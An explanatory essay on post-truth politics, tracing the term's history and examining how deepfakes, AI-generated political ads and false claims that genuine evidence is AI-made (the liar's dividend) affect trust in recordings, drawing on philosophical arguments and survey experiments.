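# Post-truth politics, deepfakes and AI-generated content

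## What is post-truth politics, and where did the idea come from?

Post-truth politics is politics in which objective facts shape public opinion less than appeals to emotion and personal belief. Oxford Dictionaries gave this definition in 2016, when it chose "post-truth" as its international word of the year. Britain had voted in June to leave the European Union, the United States had just elected Donald Trump, and commentators wanted a word for what they thought the two campaigns had in common. Use of the term rose 2,000 percent that year, according to the philosopher Michael Hannon's essay *The Politics of Post-Truth*, which is otherwise highly critical of the idea. More recently, writers have applied the term to artificial intelligence. In *Truth, post-truth, and post-fake* (2024), Brigitte Nerlich wondered whether AI-made images were opening a further, "post-fake" era. The term already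 had several meanings, and whether it fits this new use depends on which one is meant.

### The word before 2016

The earliest use Oxford found appeared in the American magazine The Nation in January 1992. In *A Government of Lies*, the playwright Steve Tesich (1992) argued that American society had chosen to live in a post-truth world. He traced the choice to Watergate, the scandal that drove President Richard Nixon from office in 1974. By his account, truth had prevailed and the system had worked, but the revelations were so painful, and came so soon after the Vietnam War, that Americans began to equate truth with bad news and no longer wanted to hear it.

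*Post-Truth and Its Consequences*, in The Nation, quotes Tesich's essay at length. Tesich argued that during Iran-Contra, the affair in which Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels, Reagan did not have to work hard at lying because he sensed that the public would accept a lapse of memory as an alibi. During the Gulf War, Americans put up with press censorship and, Tesich wrote, "saw nothing wrong with that". Dictators had always had to work to suppress the truth, but he thought Americans had made this unnecessary because they had "freely decided that we want to live in some post-truth world". His complaint is mostly about the public, which let presidents lie with little effort.

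Tesich's essay may have had little influence on later use of the phrase. In *WOTY*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, the linguist Geoff Nunberg (2016) suspected that the essay was an outlier and dated the phrase's real spread to 2004, when critics used it against George W. Bush. The journalist Eric Alterman wrote of a "post-truth presidency" in *When Presidents Lie*. In *The Post-Truth Era*, from the same year, Ralph Keyes wrote about society more broadly. He thought that people in general had come to see lies as acceptable in some situations rather than inexcusable.

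In April 2010 David Roberts, who wrote about climate policy for the online magazine Grist, published a post titled "Post-truth politics". He used the phrase for a political culture in which public opinion and media narratives had become "almost entirely disconnected from policy", meaning the content of laws. The post opens with his view that most voters know little about politics or policy (*Articles by David Roberts*, Grist). Some accounts credit Roberts with coining the phrase, but Nunberg called that a stretch, since Alterman had written of a "post-truth political environment" six years earlier.

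### McIntyre's account

The fullest attempt at a theory of post-truth is *Post-Truth* (2018), by the philosopher Lee McIntyre of Boston University. McIntyre accepts Oxford's definition but adds a sharper one, the "political subordination of reality". In a 2020 essay for Skeptic magazine, he described this as an authoritarian tactic in which someone with power asserts a falsehood despite plain evidence against it. The speaker mainly wants to show that he can say it and that nobody can punish him for it; persuading people is a side benefit. When such claims are repeated often enough, they overwhelm other information, and citizens give up on sorting true from false.

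One of McIntyre's examples comes from the day of the 2018 massacre at a Pittsburgh synagogue. Trump said he could hold a rally that night because the New York Stock Exchange had opened the day after the September 11 attacks. Reporters pointed out that the exchange had stayed closed for six days, but the rally went ahead. The case interests McIntyre because Trump faced no penalty for the false claim.

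Lee McIntyre begins his account of the causes of post-truth politics with the tobacco industry. In *Post-Truth, with Lee C. McIntyre* (2018), a Carnegie Council interview about his book, he drew on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's account of how cigarette companies responded in the 1950s to research linking smoking with lung cancer. The companies opened their own institute, hired their own scientists and bought full-page newspaper advertisements to create doubt where there was little. This worked for decades, and others used the same method on acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. McIntyre thinks politicians then concluded that if an industry can deny the science on cigarettes and get away with it, a party can deny the crime rate or the size of a crowd.

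McIntyre also describes several conditions that made audiences more receptive. Cognitive biases, such as the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, are old and affect everyone. Growing partisanship increased their influence, while newspapers declined and social media rose. McIntyre's summary of the book also lists fake news as a political tool. He sees Trump as a result of post-truth rather than the person who started it.

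His most disputable cause is postmodernism. He says that scholars who questioned objective truth in order to free people from oppression developed ideas that the political right later used as weapons. He concedes that conservative strategists are perhaps not reading Foucault or Derrida, and tobacco companies disputed the evidence on smoking in the 1950s without them, so his argument seems to depend least on this cause. None of the causes he lists involves AI.

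### One false claim, four ways

Suppose a governor announces that violent crime in the state doubled last year, when police figures show that it fell. If the governor has read the figures and hopes nobody else will, this is an ordinary lie. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it.

In *On Bullshit* (2005), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar from a speaker who "does not care whether the things he says describe reality correctly". A governor who makes a claim about crime to sound tough, without ever looking up the figures, is the second kind of speaker, even if the claim happens to be true. Frankfurt thought that democracies encourage this because they expect citizens to hold opinions on everything, including matters they know nothing about.

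An example of post-truth in McIntyre's sense is a governor who says crime has doubled while police figures on a screen behind the podium show that it hasn't. The governor dismisses the statisticians as political enemies and loses no support. Everyone in the room can see the figures, so the governor isn't concealing the truth. As McIntyre puts it, "no one is asking for your agreement".

In her 1967 essay "Truth and Politics", Hannah Arendt considered what years of political lying do to the public. She argued that factual truth is far easier to destroy than a theorem because it depends on witnesses and records. If a governor's office falsely claimed every week that there was a crime wave, had the police reissue their tables to match, and dismissed anyone who objected, Arendt would expect citizens to lose "the sense by which we take our bearings in the real world" rather than sincerely believe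 the claim, and even an honest figure would no longer convince them. The journalist Charles Lewis (2017) quotes her passage on this loss in *Truth and Lies in the Trump Era*.

Lying and bullshitting are things a speaker does, whereas Oxford's definition of post-truth describes circumstances. A society could have plenty of liars without being post-truth, as long as being exposed still had consequences for them. Hannon finds Frankfurt's idea of bullshit little use for understanding voters because, although some politicians may be bullshitters, most citizens believe their political views and are baffled that anyone disagrees. When one in seven Americans tells a pollster that Barack Obama is the antichrist, Hannon suspects that many are showing support for their political side, and even then their loyalty is real.

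### Objections to the label

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the claim "we live in a post-truth era" undermines itself, because if it is true, then truth still matters. McIntyre replied that he had claimed only that truth was under threat, not that it had stopped mattering. Pinker also noted that fake news made up less than 1 percent of online communication before the 2016 election. McIntyre answered that, according to the same research, false stories had reached more than a quarter of the electorate. Both figures can be right, but neither measures whether fake news changed anyone's vote.

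A more serious complaint is that "post-truth" implies an earlier age of truth. Hannon reads Oxford's definition as nostalgia for an age of facts that never existed, since lies, spin and propaganda have always been normal in politics. In *Are we Really Past Truth*, the historian Sophia Rosenfeld (2021) argues that truth has been unstable and contested in public life since modern democracies began in the late eighteenth century, though she grants that the term accurately describes some present conditions. McIntyre agrees that politicians have always lied, so the two sides disagree about degree.

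Hannon mainly objects to how people use the word. Calling opponents "post-truth" explains their disagreement by saying they don't care about facts. This ignores the possibility that the question is hard, as the costs and benefits of Covid lockdowns were, or that the opponents trusted bad sources for much the same reasons that other people trust good ones. It also suggests that half the electorate doesn't deserve a hearing, which is an odd position for people who say they are defending democracy. The media scholars Johan Farkas and Jannick Schou call the accompanying belief that facts are the cure "truth-based solutionism". The sociologist Steve Fuller goes further. His 2018 book on post-truth treats it as a struggle over who sets the rules for what counts as knowledge, in which experts are participants rather than neutral judges, and he does not regard their loss of authority as simply a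 bad thing.

The charge has some force against McIntyre, who says that most of his examples come from the right and refuses to balance them artificially. But the argument from complexity applies only to complex questions, and McIntyre deliberately picks simple ones, such as the date a stock exchange opened. Hannon largely sets aside whether political talk has got worse, which is partly a question of measurement.

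### What has changed, and what has not

The longest measurement comes from Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches reveals a shift from evidence*. They took some 8.4 million speeches given in the US Congress between 1879 and 2022 and scored each for the kind of language in it. They first drew up two word lists, 49 words for evidence ("fact", "proof", "statistics") and 35 for intuition ("guess", "believe", "gut"). A language model trained on the speeches then turned every word into a string of 300 numbers, a vector, so that words used in similar contexts received similar vectors. Averaging gave one vector for each list and one for each passage of speech. The score is

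score = z(cos(speech, evidence)) − z(cos(speech, intuition)),

where cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way, and z, after a correction for length, puts both similarities on a common scale. Above zero, evidence language predominates; below zero, intuition.

The average score rose from the 1940s, peaked at 0.358 in the 1975–76 session, and then fell in nearly a straight line, by about 0.03 per two-year session, to the lowest level on record. The two parties' scores fell together for most of that time, but in 2021–22 the Republican median dropped further, to −0.753, compared with −0.435 for Democrats. The timing of the peak, just after Nixon resigned, is relevant to Tesich's argument, though he was writing about the public and not about Congress.

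This is evidence that something changed, but also that there was no long golden age, because the high point in the 1970s was fairly brief and the score had already dipped in 1899–1901 and during the Depression. The early dips are less certain than the recent fall. When Aroyehun and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 592 passages, agreement for several early decades was only a little better than chance (about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For the decades from 1959 to 2008, it was 0.9 or higher.

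The score does not measure whether a statement is true, so a false statistic counts as evidence language. The intuition list also includes "lie", "propaganda" and "fake news", so a member who cites documents to accuse an opponent of lying may score as intuitive. Speeches may also have changed because they were televised, starting in 1979 in the House and 1986 in the Senate. The researchers themselves suggest that members began performing for the cameras. The score fell as the parties' voting records grew further apart (a correlation of −0.615), but the paper is inconsistent about which came first. In the main text, polarization predicts the later language score, while in a passage in the methods, the score predicts later polarization. The researchers do not claim to have shown causation.

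The most telling evidence about voters comes from two experiments during the 2016 campaign, reported by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*. They designed the experiments to test partisans when they were most likely to resist correction. In one, with samples of 1,203 and 2,983 people, some participants read an article about Trump's convention speech, which described rising crime. Others read the same article with FBI figures showing a long decline, and some of these also read a rebuttal by Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort. A control group read about birdwatching. Everyone then rated the change in crime from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more crime.

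In the smaller sample, Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 without the correction and 3.31 with it. The average was 3.62 when Manafort disputed the figures and 3.65 when he also attacked the FBI's motives, both well below the average without the correction. The same supporters rated the corrected article as less fair and the crime statistics as less accurate, even though their answers moved towards those statistics. Their opinion of Trump did not measurably change.

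The other experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate, so that participants would have little time to see the correction elsewhere. Trump had said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. After being told that unemployment had fallen in both states, his supporters shifted their views by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and Hillary Clinton's supporters shifted theirs by 0.34. Five days later, Trump supporters who had seen the correction were somewhat less likely to say that he had won the debate, but they liked him about as much as before and were as willing to vote for him.

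The voters in these experiments did accept the facts they were shown. Oxford's phrase "public opinion" covers both what people believe about crime, which a good statistic can change, and whom they support, which it mostly cannot. This fits McIntyre's missing penalty fairly well, but it does not show that the penalty used to exist, since both experiments date from one autumn. Nyhan and colleagues also tested no false claims by Clinton and corrected only one claim at a time. A long series of corrections might have more effect.

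### Terms for false and synthetic media

Arguments about AI and post-truth politics use several terms that people often confuse. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. A governor who lies about crime is spreading disinformation, while a voter who repeats the claim in good faith is spreading misinformation but not disinformation.

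Generative AI means systems that produce new text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they didn't, such as a clone of a police chief's voice confirming that crime has doubled. An AI-written article about the same imaginary crime wave is also misinformation, but it isn't a deepfake because it doesn't impersonate anyone. A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, for example by slowing or cutting real footage, or by captioning a riot abroad as one in the state capital. Once convincing fakes exist, a governor can also dismiss a genuine, damaging recording as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

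## Why might deepfakes make post-truth politics worse?

Politicians lied without consequences long before deepfakes, so deepfakes make post-truth politics worse only if they weaken something that still restrains politicians. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini argues that recordings are such a restraint, because people speak more honestly when somebody might be recording them. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis argues more narrowly that videos carry less information about what happened as fakes become more common.

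### Recordings as a backstop

Rini's subject is testimony, which for philosophers means anything one person tells another, in court or out of it. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Believing strangers is usually reasonable, partly because people who mislead others get a reputation as liars or fools.
2. Recordings add to that pressure, since one may surface and contradict the speaker.
3. They can do this only because people treat a recording as better evidence than somebody's word.
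4. Once convincing deepfakes exist and public figures start disputing recordings, a recording will count as just one more person's word.
5. Speakers will then have less reason to be honest, and listeners less reason to believe them.

Sometimes a recording exposes a particular lie. Rini calls this acute correction. Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording from her phone. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard it through his own body, but he soon resigned.

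Rini thinks the deterrent effect, which she calls passive regulation, matters more. Her example is James Comey, the FBI director whom Trump fired in 2017. When Comey accused Trump of retaliating against him, Trump tweeted that he had "better hope that there are no 'tapes'" of their conversations. No tapes appeared, and many observers believed Comey more because he knew about Nixon's tapes and had good reason to expect a tape might exist.

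This part of the argument has the least evidence. Rini suspects that people mislead each other less than they did before recording became common, but she has no measurements. Evidence language in Congress declined during the same decades that cameras spread through public life, though that decline doesn't directly measure lying.

Rini bases her claim that recordings outrank testimony on work about photographs. A painting of the temple at Agrigento in Sicily once puzzled her, because she had been there and something looked wrong. A photograph showed her that the painter had depicted the temple from an impossible angle. A photograph gives the viewer something close to seeing the place, whereas a painting is only as reliable as the painter. Rini fears that deepfakes will make recordings no more reliable than paintings.

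Regina Rini expects deepfakes to worsen post-truth politics through "backstop crises", public disputes over a recording that nobody can settle. Suppose a politician appears by video on a television news show and says something offensive. The politician's staff then insist that it was an actor using a live deepfake. Experts argue for weeks over a lip movement or half a blink, and the public divides along party lines. The dispute does damage even if nobody believes a fake, because viewers learn that they can reasonably doubt the next recording too.

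The obvious objection is that people have known for decades that anyone can alter a photograph with Photoshop, and they still mostly trust each other. Rini's best answer is that people have been able to check photographs against video. When a strange picture of Joe Biden apparently nibbling his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist looked for video of the event. Rini also points out that faking video used to be slow and expensive, so a second recording could settle doubts about the first. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and said no camera had captured it, but reporters found two videos from different angles. Someone with good enough software could now make both overnight. This answer seems stronger than the one about paintings, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what it is to see something in a photograph.

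### How much a video proves

Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless snakes that look like venomous ones. As the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris (2022) explains in *Real Fakes*, a coral snake's colouring signals danger to predators, but it gives them less information where harmless king snakes have similar colouring. A signal carries less information the more often it appears without the thing it signals.

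The numbers that follow are invented to show how this works for video. Take 10,000 rumours that a politician said something shocking, of which 10 percent are true. When the politician did say it, a video appears half the time, so the 1,000 true rumours produce 500 genuine videos. When the politician didn't say it, a fake appears 0.1 percent of the time, so the 9,000 false rumours produce 9 fakes. A viewer who sees one of these 509 videos, and can't tell the fakes apart, should be 500/509, or about 98 percent, confident that the politician said it. In general,

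P(said | video) = P(video | said) × P(said) ÷ [P(video | said) × P(said) + P(video | not said) × P(not said)],

where P(said | video) means the probability that the politician said it, given that a video has appeared. With everything else unchanged, more fakes have this effect:

| How often a fake appears when the rumour is false | Fake videos | Confidence after seeing a video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 98% |
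| 0.2% | 18 | 97% |
| 1% | 90 | 85% |
| 5% | 450 | 53% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 10% |

At 5 percent, the video still raises belief from 10 percent to 53, which is a large change but not enough to justify ending someone's career. In the last row, a video is as likely to appear when the rumour is false as when it is true, so seeing one gives the viewer no evidence either way. Fallis had something close to this extreme in mind when he said in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that videos would be "no more probative, than a drawing" once deepfakes were cheap and easy.

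Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) accept in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* that deepfakes may produce more false positives, but think the resulting threat may still be negligible. Both could be true, as in the second row, where the number of fakes doubles and confidence barely changes. The disagreement is therefore about how high the fake rate gets, which arithmetic can't settle.

Harris argues that videos become weaker evidence when convincing, relevant fakes are likely to appear, which depends on people's motives as well as their tools. Counting the deepfakes on the internet therefore doesn't measure the problem. It is as easy to fake a video of a governor uttering a platitude as one of a governor using a slur, but hardly anyone would bother to fake the platitude. The risk of fakes should then be highest for damaging clips of politicians, which voters have the most reason to check.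 This risk can be high even before any fake exists. Harris imagines a campaign that is about to make a fake of its opponent using a slur but drops the plan when a genuine recording surfaces. Voters who believe the recording are right only by luck, since they could easily have been shown the fake instead.

### Who vouches for the video

Harris (2021) gives the most practical reply to both arguments in *Video on demand*. He argues that a video's force has always depended on its source as well as its content, so a realistic clip from a dubious account may convince nobody, while a poor one from a trusted outlet may be compelling.

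In the invented example, suppose a broadcaster checks videos before showing them and catches 49 of every 50 fakes. Of the 450 fakes in the 5 percent case, 9 get through, so its viewers can again be 98 percent confident that a video it shows is genuine. If the broadcaster is so cautious that it also rejects half of the genuine videos, that figure falls only to about 97 percent, but 250 genuine recordings never reach its viewers.

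If deepfakes made viewers distrust recordings, people with little social standing would bear much of the harm. Rini notes that phone videos of police brutality have helped Black Americans confront a public that disbelieved them. If viewers no longer accepted such videos on sight, Black Americans would depend more on broadcasters to vouch for them.

Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, observes that from Rini's point of view Harris has conceded the main point, because a video that depends on its source is a kind of testimony. That seems right, but Harris may have conceded less than Rini thinks. Habgood-Coote suggests that people may already keep each other honest by comparing many sources, none of which has to be the foundation for the rest. The two reporters' videos of Lewandowski could be an example of this.

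Harris's reply never relied on fakes being poor, so better fakes weaken it less than one might expect. They do make the broadcaster's job harder. If it catches only four fakes in five, its viewers drop to 85 percent. The greater weakness, as Harris concedes in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, is that people can distrust good sources or trust bad ones. Widely trusted broadcasters showed the world the 1969 Moon landing, and some viewers still decided that it was staged.

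Two neighbours can watch the same clip supporting a rumour on the same channel and reach different conclusions without either making an error in reasoning. One thinks the channel almost never shows fakes and ends up 98 percent sure the rumour is true. The other thinks the channel shows fakes 5 percent of the time when a rumour is false, and ends up 53 percent sure. A politician who teaches supporters to distrust the channel makes them expect more fakes from it, even without making any deepfakes. This is the main way deepfakes would help the kind of politician McIntyre describes, because their existence makes the distrust sound reasonable.

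### Faked photographs before AI

Habgood-Coote's own objection is that faked images, and worries about them, are much older than deepfakes. In 1869, after William Mumler had sold portraits that appeared to show ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph again. Two years later Eugène Appert faked scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He photographed actors, replaced their heads with those of real communards and set them against real streets. The pictures sold widely as prints and postcards. Film-makers used toy boats to show naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898, and newspapers routinely altered pictures by hand.

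Better cameras didn't end this. By the late 1890s reporters had turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult, and news photographers later adopted the same standard. Habgood-Coote concludes that viewers always relied on people who made, edited and published pictures under rules their profession enforced. If so, recordings never had the independence Rini attributes to them, and deepfakes weaken recordings by degree, much as Fallis says.

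This is good evidence that trust in pictures can recover after widespread faking, but weaker evidence that it will recover now. The change took decades, and it influenced people who, unlike anonymous accounts, had editors and reputations to worry about. A political campaign has a reputation, but its supporters may not punish it for a fake that hurts the other side.

Habgood-Coote's reassurance that convincing deepfakes are hard to make has also dated, though his argument from professional norms still holds for newsrooms. In 2023 he called most deepfakes "superbly janky", citing a video of Volodymyr Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on his neck, and stressed that a good one required a lot of skill, computing power and source material. In 2025 Google and OpenAI released tools that generate video with matching speech from a typed description. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*,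 describes competently made deepfakes as nearly indistinguishable from genuine recordings, and notes that as early as 2019 criminals had cloned a chief executive's voice well enough to steal $243,000.

### Deception needs an audience that cares

A deceptive deepfake works by looking like evidence, so it depends on viewers who would change their minds when they see evidence. If the public now cares less about facts, such a video should change fewer minds, however realistic it looks.

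Cavedon-Taylor uses this to explain why deepfakes had not, on the evidence he reviewed, noticeably disrupted elections, although pornographic deepfakes were already seriously harming women. He argues that politics in many democracies is so full of spin, broken promises and lies that one more source of falsehood makes little difference. He concludes that deepfakes could do more damage to a politics that took truth more seriously, so their existence is a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, against reforming politics in that direction.

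His explanation underestimates voters. In the 2016 experiments, Trump's supporters revised their beliefs towards the FBI's crime figures after seeing them, and a convincing false video might change their beliefs too. Their support for Trump hardly changed. A deepfake could therefore deceive many people about a fact without changing their votes, so the election results would show no effect. A scandal about a candidate's own conduct might well affect votes differently from a correction about crime. Election results are also a poor test of Rini's prediction, which concerns a slow loss of honesty.

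Viewers don't have to believe a video for it to do harm. Rini describes a Reddit user who, in 2018, asked for a fake gay video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya, whom the user linked to the killing of gay people. The user wrote that "everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done". Harris similarly argues in *Video on demand* that a fake nobody believes can still leave viewers associating the person with what they saw. A correction does little against this kind of ridicule or humiliation because the audience already knows the video is fake.

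An indifferent viewer doesn't much mind whether a clip is real, and may share it even after learning that it's fake. In Walker's *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nate Persily suggests that as people consume more artificial media, they may become less able to tell true from false and may also care less about the difference. Only the second effect closely fits Oxford's definition of post-truth. It also resembles what Frankfurt calls bullshit, except that the audience, rather than the speaker, is indifferent to the truth. This would be hard to detect, because the same clip can deceive some viewers, amuse others and leave the rest indifferent.

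### The Talarico ads

Two AI-generated attack ads in 2026 depicted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. In the one from Senate Republicans, a synthetic Talarico recites posts that the real Talarico wrote. The ad carried a label saying it was AI-generated.

This ad is a hard case for the view that the problem with deepfakes is that they are false, because a viewer who concludes from it that Talarico wrote those words is correct. A screenshot of the posts would have supplied the same evidence. The video adds a face, a voice and a manner of speaking that his opponents chose for him. Someone who misses the label will wrongly think that he read the posts aloud on camera, which is a false positive in Fallis's terms.

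For viewers who do see the label, the ad works more like ridicule than deception, much as if an impressionist had read the posts. The ad isn't indifferent to truth either, because the attack depends on the posts being real, and Talarico could deny them if they were invented. If the ad fits the idea of post-truth at all, it is because the real words apparently weren't enough and the campaign wanted the emotional force of seeing him say them.

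Ken Paxton, his Republican opponent, later released an ad that went further. Walker reports that its synthetic Talarico repeated the real Talarico's remarks about biological sex, God and Christianity, but the ad combined them, changed some of the wording and sometimes removed the context. A viewer who trusted the ad would believe he had spoken sentences he never said, which is deception even though most of the material was real. Labelling the video as AI-made wouldn't fix this, because viewers still wouldn't know which words were his.

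Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotations alone, because people on the left and right both distrust AI and want authenticity. If she is right, the ad was risky because voters still care whether what they see is real. Some of the hostility to AI, though, is about data centres rather than authenticity.

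## Can politicians escape real evidence by calling it AI?

In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019) predicted that AI would soon let almost anyone make realistic video and audio of real people, and that social media would spread the results widely. They expected this to bring blackmail, faked pornography, manipulated elections and a loss of trust in institutions. They coined the term "liar's dividend" and discussed it separately because it comes from denying real evidence rather than from making a fake.

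Suppose a reporter publishes a genuine recording of a governor asking for a bribe. If voters have never heard of deepfakes, the governor will struggle to deny having spoken. Once they know that software can copy a voice, the governor can claim the recording is fake. The reporter then has to show that it is genuine, while the governor only has to keep enough voters unsure. Voters who already like the governor also get an excuse to ignore what they heard. Chesney and Citron mention a bolder version, in which the accused person makes a fake video as an alibi, but this is riskier because an expert may expose it.

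They expected the dividend to grow as the public learned about deepfakes. People who are warned that anyone can fake a video learn to doubt videos, and they can doubt genuine ones as easily as fakes. The size of this effect should depend on what people learn. If they learn only that fakes exist, they will doubt more recordings of both kinds, but if they learn to look for a second recording of the same event, they may get better at telling them apart.

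### Five experiments on false denials

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report the first experiments on whether such denials work. They recruited 15,287 American adults for five online studies. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Most participants then saw a response that the researchers had written in the politician's name. Everyone rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score.

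The researchers thought a false denial could help a politician in two ways. It could spread uncertainty, as Syria's president Bashar al-Assad did when he dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". A voter who wants to get the facts right may then give up on judging the story. A false denial could also rally supporters against an enemy. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, accused his opponents of trying to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony with "vile, vitriolic, phony tapes". This gives supporters a reason to stay loyal. The researchers wrote one denial of each type.

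Two of the experiments had the same design and compared written reports with video. The table shows how much each denial raised support compared with staying silent. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Researchers in this field usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Fieldwork | Form of the scandal | Participants | Spreading uncertainty | Rallying supporters |
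|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | 1,249 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | 1,254 | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| November 2022 | Text | 2,151 | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | 2,146 | no clear gain | +0.14 |

In the four experiments that compared denials with silence, the average gain after a written report was 0.17 for spreading uncertainty and 0.21 for rallying supporters. In the first experiment, 44 percent of the people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a denial.

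The researchers expected rallying to work mainly on the politician's own party. It raised support most there, by 0.28. Partisan loyalty alone can't explain why it also raised support by 0.17 among the opposing party's voters, who on average moved from strong to milder opposition.

It is less clear whether the denials changed what people believed. In three of the experiments, Schiff and colleagues detected no effect on belief in the scandal. In the last one, they asked more plainly whether the politician "really said" the remark, and 44 percent of people who saw no denial thought so, compared with 36 percent of those who saw the uncertainty denial and 35 percent of those who saw the rallying one. The plainer question probably deserves more weight. If the earlier results are also right, though, some participants became more willing to support the politician without doubting the story. In the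 2016 experiments on Trump's claims, voters accepted a correction without withdrawing their support, so belief and support can each change without the other.

A politician caught in a scandal can also apologize, or deny it without mentioning misinformation. An experiment in October 2021 with 2,996 participants compared these options with the uncertainty denial after a written report. The uncertainty denial gained 0.10 more support than an apology, while a plain denial did not clearly beat an apology. But the two denials differed by only 0.06, which could easily be chance.

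Fact-checks may help. In April 2021 the researchers showed some participants the uncertainty denial followed by a statement that it was false, and the politician's gain fell from 0.08 to almost nothing. But the 0.08 gain was barely detectable, so this is little evidence of whether a fact-check could undo a gain of 0.2.

In all these experiments, the denial came straight after the scandal, which may exaggerate the denial's effect. Real voters often hear a denial days later, along with other people's replies. On the other hand, the politicians had left office, and the scandals were about remarks rather than crimes. Voters may have more reason to accept an excuse from someone they still want to elect, but they may also have firmer opinions of that person.

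### Video after 2022

Denials worked against video in only one of the four tests. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people find video harder to dismiss, and they recommend using it where possible to expose politicians' misconduct. Part of the difference between video and text may come from how the denials were worded. The politician called the written story false but called the video a deepfake, which is a larger claim because somebody would have had to fabricate the video.

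The dates matter more, because the fieldwork ran from February 2021 to November 2022, ending the month OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than two years before the realistic video generators of 2025. Participants judged whether a video might be fake at a time when few people could have faked it well. Better software should weaken the reassuring result for video, since each video is weaker evidence when fakes are more common. The results for text are less likely to be out of date, since making up a quotation has never required any technology.

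There was already a hint of this in the experiments. In February 2021, 22 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes. In November 2022 only 8 percent hadn't, and this time rallying supporters did work against video. Chesney and Citron's prediction would explain the change, but so might the timing of the second experiment, just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was probably stronger. The researchers had also switched survey companies, and the new company's participants may have paid more attention to the videos. And the uncertainty denial, which depends most directly on people knowing that fakes exist, still failed. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, the researchers nevertheless suggested that false claims of deepfakes might work better as awareness grew.

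More recently, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested the tactic on genuine audiovisual evidence in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* and concluded that it "may indeed be a successful strategy". One positive experiment doesn't establish how large the benefit is or who gets it. But given this finding and the rallying result from 2022, it is unsafe to assume that video still protects the public against false denials.

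### Distrust of everything

General distrust of video is a different problem from voters believing one politician's false denial. It can help liars dismiss real videos, but it also makes their own videos less convincing, and it can develop without any politician lying. Vaccari and Chadwick, whose *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020) concerned synthetic political video, uncertainty and trust in news, worried about this kind of harm. As Schiff and colleagues quote them, deepfakes "might not always fool viewers into believing in something false" but may still make people more uncertain and distrustful, and so less able to discuss public affairs.

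According to *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a small German experiment by Weikmann and colleagues (2024) offers some support. People who had seen a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after learning that it was fake. Participants also became less confident that they could tell real media from fake, whether they had seen a real video or a manipulated one. But the researchers used only one short deepfake and did not test participants again later, so the effect may be a brief shock rather than a lasting loss of trust.

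Schiff and colleagues found that, compared with silence, a politician's false denial had no clear effect on trust in the media. Trust had little room to fall, since only 23 to 33 percent of participants who saw no denial said they trusted the media. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false denial than after an apology, possibly because the apology raised trust by confirming the reporting. These experiments tested a single denial, and repeated denials might have a larger effect.

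Simon and Altay expect people to become choosier about whom they trust, rather than sceptical of everything. This would help established broadcasters, and probably also popular online personalities whose followers feel they know them.

### Denials in practice

On August 7, 2024, Kamala Harris, then the Democratic presidential candidate, held a rally at an aircraft hangar in Detroit. Four days later Donald Trump falsely claimed in a post that "there was nobody at the plane" and that she had "A.I.'d" the crowd. Harris's campaign put the attendance at 15,000, and journalists from several news organisations had recorded the scene, according to ABC News' *Trump falsely claims a crowd photo from Harris' campaign rally in Detroit*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the photo through two detection models and found no sign of AI.

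A reporter later asked Trump why he had made the claim. He replied, "Well I can't say what was there, who was there," and then praised his own crowds, according to NPR's *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally* (2024). His shift from certainty to vagueness without admitting a mistake closely resembles the uncertainty strategy. However, he was disputing evidence of a rival's popularity rather than escaping a scandal of his own, and nobody measured whether doing so gained him support.

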